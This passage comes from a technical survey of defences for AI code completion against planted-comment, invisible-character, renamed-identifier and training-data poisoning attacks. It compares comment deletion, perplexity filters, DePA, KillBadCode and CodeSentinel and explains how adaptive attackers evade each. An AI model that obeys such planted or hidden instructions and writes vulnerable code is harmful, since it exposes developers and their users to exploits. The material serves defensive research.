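To delete comments, a sanitiser has to separate them from the rest of the code. Searching for comment symbols is not enough. In JavaScript, for example, two slashes start a comment, but they also occur in web addresses inside strings. The sanitiser therefore has to break the code into its grammatical parts, and it has to do this on an unfinished file. Jenko and colleagues replaced each comment with an empty stub, which would turn the second function into this:

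```python
def get_ticket(cur, q_id):
    #
    #
    res =
```

The main advantage of deleting all comments is that it removes the planted one whatever its wording, so it works equally well on INSEC's garbled strings and on the readable comments of later attacks. But it also removes the developer's note about closed tickets, so the engine no longer receives that requirement. The insecure query in `find_report` stays in the prompt.

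Jenko and colleagues measured how deleting comments affects correctness when there is no attack. They removed the comments from the HumanEval programming problems and asked several StarCoder models and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to fill in missing lines. The pass ratio was 89.6%, which is a similar loss of correctness to the one INSEC itself causes.

Deleting comments could affect correctness differently in ordinary files. HumanEval problems are short functions, and much of the task description is in a comment or a docstring, the text that documents a Python function. Ordinary files often contain fewer comments, and the engine may be able to predict the next line from function names and surrounding code, which would make the loss smaller. However, the test removed only one line from each finished solution, so the engines still had the rest of the function. The loss would be much larger for a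 developer who writes a comment and waits for the engine to produce the whole function, because the sanitiser would delete the request. Jenko and colleagues expect developers to find this frustrating and cite earlier work suggesting that developers rarely accept less correct code in exchange for security.

Deleting comments can also remove code. Early versions of Copilot inserted snippets from neighbouring files as comments to avoid disturbing the current file's syntax. If the service had filtered out every comment, it would have removed those snippets too. Docstrings are also difficult to handle because Python treats them as strings, not comments. Keeping them lets an attacker plant text there, but removing them deprives the engine of the best description of what a function does.

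An attacker can also put the text outside a comment. In one experiment on StarCoder-3B, Jenko and colleagues inserted the attack string at the start of the line to be completed, without a comment marker. The vulnerability rate was only about 6 percentage points lower than with the marker. Functional correctness was about 11 points lower, probably because stray words in code tend to break it. Deleting comments would therefore make this attack somewhat weaker and easier to notice, but would not stop it. An attacker might avoid some of the loss by putting the text in a string, where any wording is valid code, though Jenko and colleagues did not test this.

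They also did not measure the vulnerability rate after deleting comments, so the size of the security benefit is an inference. Deletion should stop an attack that consists only of a comment. It would also remove developers' notes about which inputs need checking, and this might make the engine's ordinary suggestions less secure.

### Restricting the prompt to ASCII

ASCII is a set of 128 characters that covers English letters, digits, common punctuation and control codes. Many of INSEC's strings contain emoji and letters from other alphabets, so removing all non-ASCII characters might seem a good defence.

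Jenko and colleagues tested this idea against an attacker who knew about the filter and found that it did not measurably weaken the attack. They reran their search on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct using only ASCII text. The resulting strings raised the vulnerability rate from 17.1% to 73.1%, compared with 72.5% for unrestricted strings. Correctness was almost unchanged, at 98.3% with one completion per task and 99.9% with ten.

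Two of their case studies suggest why. In a Go encryption task, the search started from a short English phrase that already made CodeLlama-7B produce a weak key every time, and it left the phrase unchanged. In a Python path traversal task, a plain starting phrase produced vulnerable code in 65% of completions on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and adding non-ASCII symbols raised this to 96%. A filter that stripped the symbols would probably leave much of the phrase's effect.

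The filter would change nothing in the ticket example, because the planted comment is in English. It would mainly affect developers who write in other languages. A Japanese developer's comments would disappear from the prompt, and so would accented letters in names and test data. Jenko and colleagues don't quantify this loss, but there is little reason to accept any loss for a filter that an attacker can avoid so easily.

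### Removing invisible and direction-changing characters

A narrower filter removes only characters that make the text on screen differ from the text the model receives. Source code rarely needs these characters, so the filter removes much less useful text than a general ban on non-ASCII characters.

Unicode includes control characters that change the direction of text, so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear beside English. Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, showed how an attacker can use these characters to deceive people who review code. The reviewer sees the code in a different order from the one in which it is stored and compiled. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), most compilers accept these characters inside comments and strings.

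Direction controls can make text appear on screen in a different order from the one in which it is stored. A language model receives the stored order, so a reviewer could approve a comment that looks harmless but gives the model a different instruction. If the sanitiser deletes the controls, English text appears on screen in its stored order and anyone who inspects the cleaned prompt sees the wording the model receives, but the instruction remains in the prompt.

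Text can also be invisible. In March 2025 the firm Pillar Security described an attack it called the "Rules File Backdoor". Rules files contain standing instructions for an AI coding assistant, and developers often share them between projects. Pillar used invisible characters to hide instructions in such a file, and Cursor and Copilot then added malicious code without mentioning it to the developer. Removing the invisible characters would have removed or broken up the hidden instructions.

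A sanitiser has to handle several kinds of character. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) distinguishes four ways of altering code imperceptibly: reordering it, inserting invisible characters, hiding text with backspace characters, and replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. A sanitiser can delete the characters used in the first three. Look-alikes are harder to remove because a Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin "a" is normal in Russian text. The sanitiser could instead flag words that mix alphabets, using the Unicode Consortium's tables of easily confused characters.

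Even the list of characters to delete needs care. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested the 235 characters in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories and found 130 that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. The 130 exclude some direction controls, such as the right-to-left override, because these visibly change the layout, so a filter using this list would miss some Trojan Source attacks. Deleting all 235 would destroy the structure of Python code, because they include tabs and line breaks. It would also miss variation selectors, which are invisible but belong to another category.

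It is less clear how often a completion engine would follow invisible instructions. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) examined 8,308 outputs from five models and found that the models followed such instructions orders of magnitude more often when they could use tools. Which encoding worked depended on the model's provider. A basic completion engine has no tools, so it may be much less susceptible than an agent.

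Invisible characters can also influence which files enter the prompt. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes an earlier attack, RAG-Pull, that hides characters in queries or code repositories to direct a search towards malicious code. The editor should therefore remove invisible characters before it searches for context, and the service should remove them again before the model processes the prompt.

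Code hosts and editors have mostly responded with warnings. Boucher and Anderson notified 19 organisations in 2021, and many then released updates, according to Vumetric's *‘Trojan Source’ Hides Invisible Bugs in Source Code* (2021). Boucher and Anderson recommend in *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* that editors and code hosts mark direction-changing characters and look-alike letters with symbols or warnings. GitHub has warned about direction-changing characters since 2021 and about hidden text more generally since 2025, and VS Code highlights invisible and easily confused characters.

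These warnings help a person who opens the file, but the editor may add part of a file to the prompt without anyone reading it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned text, recording what the filter removed, and raising an alert when invisible characters appear near code. A completion service could do this with few false alarms, because most source files contain no such characters. But Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate letters, and some emoji use another to join symbols, so the service should clean only its own copy of the text, not the developer's file.

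In the ticket example, this filter would help only if the attacker had hidden the planted comment, because it leaves visible comments untouched, including malicious ones.

### Asking for secure code

A defender can also add text to the prompt. Jenko and colleagues inserted the comment "This code should be secure" on the line above the attack string. In the ticket example, the result would look like this:

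```python
def get_ticket(cur, q_id):
    # return the matching row, or None if the ticket is closed
    # This code should be secure
    # [planted comment in favour of string formatting]
    res =
```

On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the attack raised the vulnerability rate from 22% to 76%. The security reminder lowered it to 62%, undoing about a quarter of the increase.

This result probably overstates the protection, because Jenko and colleagues developed the attack strings without the reminder. An attacker who expected the reminder could rerun the search with it in place and keep the strings that still worked. Jenko and colleagues did not test this. A single line barely lengthens the prompt, so the main drawback would be any loss of correctness, but they report no pass ratio for the reminder.

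The reminder may be weak because it is a general instruction to write secure code, with no detail about what secure code looks like here, while the planted comment gives a specific way to write the line. A service that also deletes comments would have to add the reminder afterwards, or it would delete the reminder too.

### Retrieving specific security guidance

CodeGuarder replaces the general reminder with guidance specific to the task. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a defense for retrieval-augmented code generation, in which a system searches a collection of existing code for examples similar to a request and gives them to the model. If an attacker adds vulnerable code to the collection, the system may retrieve it as an example.

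Lin and colleagues first built a library of security notes from 12,053 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. For each pair, a language model wrote down what the function does, what caused the vulnerability and how the repair works, with code for the last two. When a request arrives, CodeGuarder proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model divides the request into smaller tasks, such as allocating memory or copying a string.
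2. CodeGuarder retrieves the notes whose functions most resemble each task.
3. It estimates the risk of each task and keeps the notes for the five riskiest.
4. It adds these notes to the prompt beside the retrieved code examples.

The risk score for a task $q$ is

$$W_q = \sum_{s \in S'_q} w_s,$$

where $S'_q$ is the set of notes retrieved for the task and $w_s$ is the weight of note $s$. The weight reflects how often that type of weakness appeared in an earlier study of code from 13 language models. A note about null pointers, a common memory error, has a weight of 0.40. Any weakness missing from the study's list has a weight of 0.01.

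SQL injection is not on that list, so three notes about it would give the database query in the ticket example a score of 0.03, while three notes about null pointers would give a memory task 1.20. `get_ticket` is so short that its query would almost certainly still be among the five tasks that keep their notes, but in a longer request CodeGuarder could discard the notes about SQL injection and keep less relevant ones. A provider whose customers mostly write web applications would need different weights.

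Without poisoned code, CodeGuarder raised the share of secure completions from 60.84% to 73.08%, averaged over four models and four languages. This is a gain of about 12 percentage points, or the 20.12% relative improvement that Lin and colleagues report. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, gained 18 points, while the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-V2 gained 8. Lin and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be worse at following the added guidance. With poisoned code in the collection, they report relative improvements of 31.53% when the attacker knew the requests in advance and 21.91% when the attacker did not. They found no loss of functional correctness.

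Gadey and colleagues then tested CodeGuarder against a more targeted attack, in which the attacker anticipates a programming task and plants one example written for it. They took 85 secure functions in Java and C, introduced a chosen weakness into each, and added a comment falsely claiming the code was safe. They mixed these with 12,053 harmless functions and asked three models to carry out the matching tasks. An attack counted as successful if the system retrieved the planted function and the generated code contained the chosen weakness.

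| Model | Successful attacks without a defence | Successful attacks with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 | 34 of 85 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 | 60 of 85 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 | 51 of 85 |

CodeGuarder helped every model, but Code Llama still produced the chosen weakness in 60 of 85 cases. Code Llama produced it in 25 cases when Gadey and colleagues replaced the planted functions with the secure originals and used no defence. For SQL injection, CodeGuarder reduced successful attacks on Code Llama from 9 of 10 to 5 of 10. CodeGuarder adds guidance without removing anything, so the system still retrieved 84 of the 85 planted functions. In the ticket example, a note recommending a placeholder would compete with both the planted comment and `find_report`.

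The exact rates depend on how the researchers identified vulnerable code. Gadey and colleagues used a language model as the judge. When a second judge assessed the Qwen results, the attack success rate rose from 40% to 61% with CodeGuarder and from 80% to 100% without a defence. CodeGuarder reduced successful attacks under both judges, but many still succeeded. The attacker did not know about the defence, so these figures do not show how CodeGuarder would perform against an adaptive attacker.

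The attack is narrower than INSEC because each planted function targets one anticipated task. On 50 other programming tasks, the system retrieved a planted function in 8 cases, 6 of which led to vulnerable code. The attack is therefore much less effective when the attacker wrongly predicts what developers will ask for.

CodeGuarder would be difficult to use for inline completion in its present form. In Gadey and colleagues' tests on a laptop, it increased the average length from 1,238 to 2,236 tokens and the average response time from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. A suggestion that arrives several seconds late is of little use to someone still typing. CodeGuarder also needs a written request that it can divide into tasks, but a completion engine often receives only unfinished code. A provider might get part of the benefit by preparing short security notes for common operations, such as database queries,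 and adding the relevant note whenever one of those operations appears near the cursor.

### Attacks that need no comment

Gadey and colleagues also ran their attack without the false safety comments. On Code Llama without a defence, it succeeded in 77 of 85 cases, compared with 79 with the comments. Deleting the comments would have prevented very few of these attacks, because the insecure code was almost as effective on its own. `find_report` could have the same effect in the ticket example.

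An attacker may not need to plant insecure code. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that changes only names, so the altered program behaves exactly as before. In the demonstration, Copilot wrote a secure database search for a web application that contained a variable called `USE_RAW_QUERIES`. After the researchers renamed it `RAW_QUERIES`, Copilot wrote a search vulnerable to SQL injection. The attack also worked when the variable was in another file. The researchers reported the problem to GitHub, and this particular attack no longer works.

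The researchers then automated the search for harmful names and tested it on eight models. For each task that a model had originally solved correctly and securely, the attack counted as successful if a renaming led to code that still worked but failed a security test. The average success rate was 52.26%, with 50% for GPT-4.1 and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the cases they examined closely, the model left out a safety check. For example, after they renamed one helper function, GPT-4.1's code no longer checked for line breaks in text that it placed in a web response header.

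These figures need some caution because the benchmark was small and each attack took thousands of queries on average to find a name that worked for one task. The attacker also needs permission to change the project's code and must predict which parts the assistant will include in the prompt. XOXO is therefore harder to use widely than INSEC, which needs only one string for many requests. In a related test that introduced ordinary bugs, larger models resisted better than smaller ones from the same family. Jenko and colleagues expected more capable models to be easier to attack, but their expectation and this result could both be correct, since following a comment and reacting to a variable name are different behaviours.

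None of the rules above removes a renamed variable, because the new name is plain ASCII and is not part of a comment. A security reminder or retrieved guidance might still lead the engine to include the missing check, but Štorek and colleagues did not test either.

They do discuss normalising the code, which means replacing descriptive names with neutral ones before the model processes the prompt. Together with comment deletion, this would turn the ticket example into the following:

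```python
v1 = False

def f1(v2, v3):
    return v2.exec("SELECT * FROM r WHERE name = '{}'".format(v3))

def f2(v2, v4):
    v5 =
```

Renaming removes the misleading name, but it also removes every sign that `f2` should fetch a ticket. The service would also have to restore the original names in the suggestion. The insecure query in `f1` remains, because the sanitiser cannot rename SQL commands or library functions without breaking the code. Štorek and colleagues did not measure this defence, but they expect it to make suggestions much worse, since models rely heavily on descriptive names.

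The researchers measured only one defence, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the attack paired with the correct answers. The attack still succeeded in 87% of cases on CodeT5+, about 10 percentage points less than before, and in more than 99% on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The result is discouraging, but these are small models that the researchers had trained to judge whether a function contains a defect. The test did not involve writing code, so it does not show how similar training would affect a modern completion engine.

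Human reviewers are unlikely to catch the attack, because the renaming looks like routine tidying. None of the seven coding assistants that Štorek and colleagues surveyed let developers view, limit or log the context it gathered automatically. A filter that searches prompts for known attacks has a similar problem, because a renamed variable is ordinary code. Blocking such names would also block many harmless requests.

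## Rejecting prompts with improbable text

A renamed variable looks like ordinary code, but most of INSEC's attack strings do not. A service could therefore reject prompts whose text is too improbable. This defense is called perplexity filtering, after perplexity, the usual measure of how improbable text is.

### From the formula to a threshold

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of this probability is the token's loss. A token with a probability of 22% has a loss of about 1.5, and one with a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a loss of about 10. The perplexity of a text $X$ with $n$ tokens is the exponential of its average loss:

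$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold $T$.

A provider can compute perplexity with the completion engine's own model, which has to process the prompt anyway. A company that buys completions may not receive the token probabilities needed for this, and would then need a surrogate model, a local model that scores the text in place of the main one.

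The filter that researchers have tried on completion engines comes from work on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested it against an attack that appends 20 nonsensical tokens to a harmful request. They set $T$ to the highest perplexity of any request in a reference set without the added tokens, so the filter let all of those requests through. A second version divided each prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejected the prompt if any window had too high a perplexity. Across five models, at most 1% of the attacked prompts passed the first version, and none passed the second.

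The same thresholds worked less well on ordinary instructions to a chatbot. Jain and colleagues found that the first filter flagged about 6% of these on average and the second about 9%, with 16% for one model. They considered this too many to reject and suggested applying further defences to flagged prompts instead.

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for strings with low perplexity. These strings almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and strings optimized to that point hardly helped the jailbreak. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 made it more effective and harder to detect. They concluded that the filter was difficult to evade with the search methods of 2023, but *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later reported a successful adaptive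 attack on a windowed filter protecting a strongly safety-trained model.

### How a long prompt hides a short string

A jailbreak string makes up a large part of a short chat message, whereas INSEC's strings are only five to ten tokens long and sit in a prompt full of code. Suppose that a prompt has 400 tokens with an average loss of 1.5, and an attacker adds five tokens with a loss of 10 each. The total loss rises from 600 to 650, spread over 405 tokens. The result depends on how much text the filter scores at once:

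| Text scored | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 original tokens | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| All 405 tokens | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| A ten-token window holding the string and five ordinary tokens | 5.75 | 314 |
| The five added tokens alone | 10.00 | about 22,000 |

The string raises the perplexity of the whole prompt only from 4.5 to 5.0. A harmless file with an average loss of 1.7 would have a perplexity of 5.5, so a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also reject that file.

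Smaller windows make the string much easier to detect, but they also flag harmless text that is hard to predict, such as a cryptographic hash written in hexadecimal digits. If each token covers two random digits, it has 256 equally likely values, so even a model that recognises the format perfectly cannot bring the perplexity of the hash below 256, which is close to the attacked window's 314. False alarms also add up across the windows in a prompt. With 41 windows and a false positive rate of 0.1% for each, about 4% of harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. A developer whose editor sends 500 requests a day would get about 20 false alarms daily.

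Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics among the content that may have naturally high perplexity. Research on the statistics of source code, however, has found that most code is repetitive and easy to predict. Both can be true of the same file, which may consist mostly of routine statements but include a hash, an access key or an unfamiliar name that is hard to predict.

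Differences between prompts cause further errors. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varied so much between prompts that any single threshold would produce many false alarms or miss many attacks. Its prompts came from spam detection and harmful-request tasks, but code completion requests probably vary at least as much, since they range from a few lines of a new script to several files of an old project.

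### INSEC against the filter

Jenko and colleagues tested Jain's filter on INSEC with two thresholds. They chose the first to maximise the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

With this threshold, the filter caught over 89% of the attacked requests in the security test set. But on ordinary programming tasks, the pass ratio fell below 29.8%. The engine could have solved most of these tasks, but the filter rejected the requests. Even with ten attempts per task, the pass ratio was below 29.4%.

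Jenko and colleagues set the second threshold at the highest perplexity among the benign prompts, so that the filter would refuse none of them. Recall was 0%, so at least one benign prompt was at least as improbable as every attacked one. Dilution would produce this result if the filter scored whole prompts, but they do not specify whether it scored whole prompts or windows.

They attribute the loss on ordinary tasks to INSEC's use of one string for every request, because a filter that detects the string in a database query will also detect it in a sorting function. If so, the 29.8% applies to developers under attack, and the loss for developers whose requests are unaltered remains unknown. The security tasks and ordinary tasks also differ in length and content, so a threshold tuned on the former may be too low for short programming exercises.

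The F1 score is also a poor guide for choosing a threshold in real use, because it depends on the share of attacks in the test data, and attacked requests are presumably far rarer in practice. A provider would have to choose a higher threshold to avoid frequent false alarms, and the second test suggests recall could then be very low.

### Removing the text instead of refusing the request

Most of the loss in the first test came from refusing the whole request. If the service could find and delete the attack string, an ordinary request from a compromised editor would return to its original form, and the engine could complete it as usual. The pass ratio should then be close to 100%. A false alarm would also do less harm, because the developer would lose one comment from the prompt instead of the whole suggestion.

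Deleting only the improbable comments should reduce correctness less than deleting every comment did in Jenko and colleagues' experiment, though they did not test this.

To delete the string, the service would have to locate it, so a score for the whole prompt would not be enough. It would also have to avoid deleting code that is needed. Removing a comment never breaks the syntax, but an improbable line of working code might define a variable that the next line uses. The service could delete only comments, but it would then miss strings placed elsewhere, which are also effective.

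### Scoring one line at a time

Two methods for finding poisoned training data score smaller units of code. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes code containing a trigger, hoping that someone will train a model on the code. A model trained this way learns to associate the trigger with an output the attacker wants. Some triggers are dead code, meaning lines that have no effect when the program runs.

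Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, present DePA, which looks for dead code by deleting one line at a time. Let $t$ be a description of what the program should do, and let $c_{-j}$ be the program without line $j$. In a program of $n$ lines, the score of line $i$ is the average perplexity of all the shortened versions that still contain it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{line}}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{PPL}(t + c_{-j}).$$

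DePA then calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these scores within the program and flags any line that scores above $\mu + 1.5\sigma$.

Suppose a program has ten lines. Deleting any of nine ordinary lines leaves a perplexity of 5.0, while deleting the tenth, a piece of dead code, lowers it to 4.0. The dead line's score is 5.0, because every version that contains it has that perplexity. Each ordinary line scores about 4.89, because one of the nine versions that contain it has a perplexity of 4.0. Although the scores differ by only about 0.11, the dead line's score is three standard deviations above the mean, so DePA flags it.

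DePA derives its threshold from the program itself, so it can handle programs that are unusual throughout. However, the most improbable line in a clean program can still exceed the threshold. If line scores were independent and normally distributed, about 7% of harmless lines would be flagged. A clean program of 11 lines would have roughly an even chance of containing at least one flagged line, and a clean program of 40 lines would almost always contain one.

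The results are consistent with this problem. Tsai and colleagues added dead code to 5% of the samples in standard sets of Python exercises. DePA's average F1 score for identifying poisoned samples was 0.28. If DePA had caught every poisoned sample, this score would mean about five out of six flagged samples were clean. Raising the threshold to 1.9 standard deviations increased the score to 0.45. DePA was much better at locating the dead code within poisoned samples, with an accuracy of 0.85.

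DePA still did better than ONION, an earlier method that deletes single words or tokens. One version of ONION scored 0.09, about what a detector would achieve by flagging everything. When Tsai and colleagues used an automated search to find dead code that would evade DePA, its F1 score fell to 0.19 and its accuracy in locating the code fell to 0.70.

### Adding up the evidence across a dataset

KillBadCode, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, deletes one token at a time and combines the results from the whole dataset. Let $H(s)$ be the average loss of a code snippet $s$, and $H(s_{-i})$ its average loss without the token in position $i$. The suspicion score of a token $t$ is the total improvement from deleting it wherever it occurs:

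$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{(s,i)\,:\,s_i = t}\max\big(0,\; H(s) - H(s_{-i})\big).$$

KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and discards every sample that contains one. Across 20 combinations of attack and task, it caught all the poisoned samples and wrongly discarded 8.30% of the clean ones.

Summing the score changes across the dataset is essential. In one snippet that Sun and colleagues examined, deleting the harmless token `hex` improved the score more than deleting the trigger did. Across the whole dataset, deleting the trigger improved the score more, because the trigger repeatedly made the code less natural.

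KillBadCode also uses a very simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it. A more capable model is not necessarily a better detector. On one poisoned dataset, KillBadCode had a false positive rate of 3.81%, compared with 92.87% when Sun and colleagues used CodeLlama, a much larger model. They explain that the simple model's predictions change sharply when a token was not in its training data, while a large model can use the rest of the file to keep its predictions stable.

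KillBadCode remained effective against attackers who chose more natural triggers, with an average recall of about 95% or more. An attacker could instead use a very common token such as `get`, which barely changes the perplexity. But so much clean code contains `get` that the model in training does not learn a strong link between the token and the attacker's output, and the poisoning largely fails. This protection does not apply to live prompts, because the engine can already interpret the words in a planted comment without learning such a link. An attacker can therefore use common words there without losing the effect.

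### What changes with live prompts

A completion service has only a fraction of a second to filter a prompt and may need the text it discards, whereas someone cleaning a training set can wait for hours and discard a clean sample with little harm. DePA's running time grows quickly with the length of the code, because it scores the whole program once for every deleted line. On two high-end graphics cards, it took about 0.4 seconds per program in a set averaging 8 lines and 11 seconds in a set averaging 27. A prompt with several hundred lines would take far too long. Such a prompt would also usually lack the description $t$, and its code would be unfinished.

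KillBadCode's simple model is fast, but the method adds up results across many code samples, and a prompt provides only one. A project's own function names could trigger false alarms because they don't appear in the clean code used to train the model. Sun and colleagues also warn that the method is unsuitable for triggers in comments, where INSEC puts its string.

*CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested DePA and KillBadCode on prompt context. On INSEC, DePA's F1 score was 0.61 and KillBadCode's was 0.32. Attacks optimised against DePA cut its score by more than half.

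For planted content, a service could avoid the time limit by scoring each file when it enters the project and storing the result. It could then use a slow method on a library that changes only a few times a year. Scoring files would not catch tampered requests, because the string never appears in a file. But INSEC inserts the same string into every request, so the provider could add up scores across one developer's requests, much as KillBadCode does across a dataset. No one appears to have tested either approach.

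### ShadowCode

Fine-grained scoring should work well against the strings used in ShadowCode, a planted-content attack. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *TPIA*, the attack's earlier name. An attacker places a string of about 12 tokens in a comment, or another part of the code that does nothing when the program runs, in a library or published snippet. The attacker then waits for an editor or search system to add that code to a prompt. Yang and colleagues optimise the string on an open model whose parameters they can inspect, whereas INSEC needs only a model's completions.

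The attack succeeded if the engine wrote the attacker's chosen code in the chosen place. Across 31 combinations of goal and programming language, the average success rate on three open models was 84.5%. Strings developed on an open model also worked on the version of Copilot available at the time, in 90.4% of cases for Python, 74.4% for Java and 67.7% for C and C++. Jenko and colleagues point out that the study did not measure whether the rest of the suggested code still worked, so it's unclear how easily developers would notice the attack.

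Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. They first compared the internal representations that CodeGemma-2B, one of the open models, produced for 1,640 code segments with and without the string. In a two-dimensional plot, the two groups overlapped almost completely. This is fairly weak evidence that the string can't be detected, because a trained classifier might find differences that the plot does not show. Each representation also summarises a whole segment, so the effect of a 12-token string may be diluted, just as it is in an average loss.

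They then deleted random characters from the attack string. The attack still often succeeded with half the characters missing, which suggests that a filter would have to remove most of the string. Moving the string from the comment into a variable assignment reduced success by only 6 to 8 percentage points, and putting it in text that the program prints reduced it by 9 to 15 points. As with INSEC, an attacker could therefore get around a filter that deletes comments.

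Neither test measured perplexity. However, Yang and colleagues concede that their strings do not look fully natural in context, so a filter that scores short passages should catch some of them. Cheng and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.54 for DePA on ShadowCode, which supports this but also implies many errors.

### Why plain instructions pass

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a harmful instruction can be highly predictable. In the ticket example, a planted comment might recommend string formatting in one grammatical English sentence. That sentence would use common words and resemble thousands of real comments about how a project builds its queries, so the model's loss on it should be no higher than on the developer's own note about closed tickets.

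The comment contains no improbable part to isolate, so changing the scored unit does not help. Lowering the threshold helps little because comments are usually harder to predict than the code around them. A filter strict enough to catch ordinary English would delete most comments and reduce correctness about as much as deleting them all.

Google's tests on Gemini show the same limit. The perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings, but poorly against one that produced readable text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, an attack designed to produce fluent text increased the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 cases. Zhao and Geng's ABCC comments should be at least as hard to detect, because a language model wrote them and another language model will usually assign them high probability too.

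The filter could still force attackers to give up optimised strings, which would weaken some attacks. On StarCoder-3B, INSEC's starting phrases alone reached a vulnerability rate of about 50%, and optimisation raised it considerably. But the starting phrases take almost no effort to write, and the plain comments in the Oxford study worked without optimisation.

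## Locating and neutralising suspect parts of the code

A planted comment in ordinary English can pass a perplexity filter, but it only works if it changes what the engine writes. A sanitiser could therefore look for text that has a large effect on the model's predictions, even if it reads naturally. CodeSentinel, which Cheng and colleagues presented in June 2026, combines this idea with rule checks and improbability scores. It examines each part of the code separately and neutralises only the parts it flags, so most of the developer's comments should stay in the prompt.

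### Choosing the candidates

CodeSentinel treats the developer's own prompt as trusted and checks only code from elsewhere, such as retrieved files. This suits attacks that plant content in those sources, but if an attacker tampered with the request itself, the service would have to check everything.

Tree-sitter, a parser that many code editors use, first turns the code into a concrete syntax tree. Each node stands for one piece of the code, such as a function, a comment or a name, and records where that piece begins and ends. Tree-sitter can also parse unfinished code, which a completion request nearly always contains.

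CodeSentinel then selects four types of node that can influence a model while having little or no effect when the program runs. They are comments, text strings, identifiers (the names of variables and functions), and blocks of code with only a weak connection to the rest of the program. In the ticket example, the candidates would include these:

| Candidate | Type | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|
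| The planted comment | Comment | An empty comment |
| The developer's note about closed tickets | Comment | An empty comment |
| `"SELECT * FROM r WHERE name = '{}'"` | String | A harmless string |
| `USE_RAW_QUERIES` | Identifier | A new name, used consistently |

Recent attacks suggest that defences should check more than comments. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) found that stripping comments did not remove attacks hidden in identifiers and unused branches. Renaming a few identifiers at random and taking a majority vote over five versions also failed to stop attacks that used optimised names. *NameTrap* (2026) used natural-looking variable names to steer coding agents towards vulnerabilities. Across 30 combinations of agent and model, a reminder to write secure code lowered the attack's average success rate only from 22.3% to 19.2%, and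 raised the rate in 15 of them. The names make the insecure choice look like an accepted convention of the project, so they do not contradict the reminder.

Some planted code still falls outside the four types. For example, an attacker can plant a working function that omits an input check. If the program uses that function, there is no suspicious node to remove, because the weakness is a missing line.

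### Rule checks

CodeSentinel passes the candidates through three layers, starting with the one that needs the least computation. Once a layer flags a node, the later layers skip it. CodeSentinel edits the code only after all three have finished, because changing one node earlier would alter the scores of the others.

The rule layer gives each node $n$ three risk scores between 0 and 1 and keeps the highest:

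$$s_1(n) = \max\big(R_{\text{regex}}(n),\; R_{\text{lex}}(n),\; R_{\text{graph}}(n)\big).$$

$R_{\text{regex}}$ rises when the text contains phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. $R_{\text{lex}}$ covers invisible characters, large numbers of non-ASCII symbols, odd punctuation and very long unbroken strings. $R_{\text{graph}}$ looks for decoys, meaning code that attracts the model's attention but does little in the program:

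$$R_{\text{graph}}(n) = \mathrm{Sal}(n)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Reach}(n)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Sal}(n)$ estimates how prominent the node is to the model, and $\mathrm{Reach}(n)$ estimates how well the program's entry points connect to it. Both range from 0 to 1. A prominent function that nothing calls might have a salience of 0.9 and a reachability of 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.81. If its reachability were 0.9, its risk would be 0.09.

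Reachability could be hard to estimate from a completion prompt because the prompt contains only fragments of several files. In the ticket example, `find_report` appears without any of the code that calls it, so it looks disconnected even though the project may use it every day. A function the developer has just written also looks disconnected because it has no callers yet.

### Scoring the least probable tokens in each node

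The next layer looks for improbable text, as perplexity filters do, but within one node at a time. A surrogate model gives each token a loss, and CodeSentinel averages only the highest losses in the node. The fraction of tokens it includes is

$$k(n) = k_{\text{base}} \cdot \frac{H(n)}{\log N(n)},$$

within fixed upper and lower limits. $N(n)$ is the number of tokens in the node, $k_{\text{base}}$ is a starting fraction for that type of node, and $H(n)$ is the entropy of the losses, which measures how evenly they spread across the tokens. If a few tokens account for most of the loss, the entropy falls and the average covers fewer tokens.

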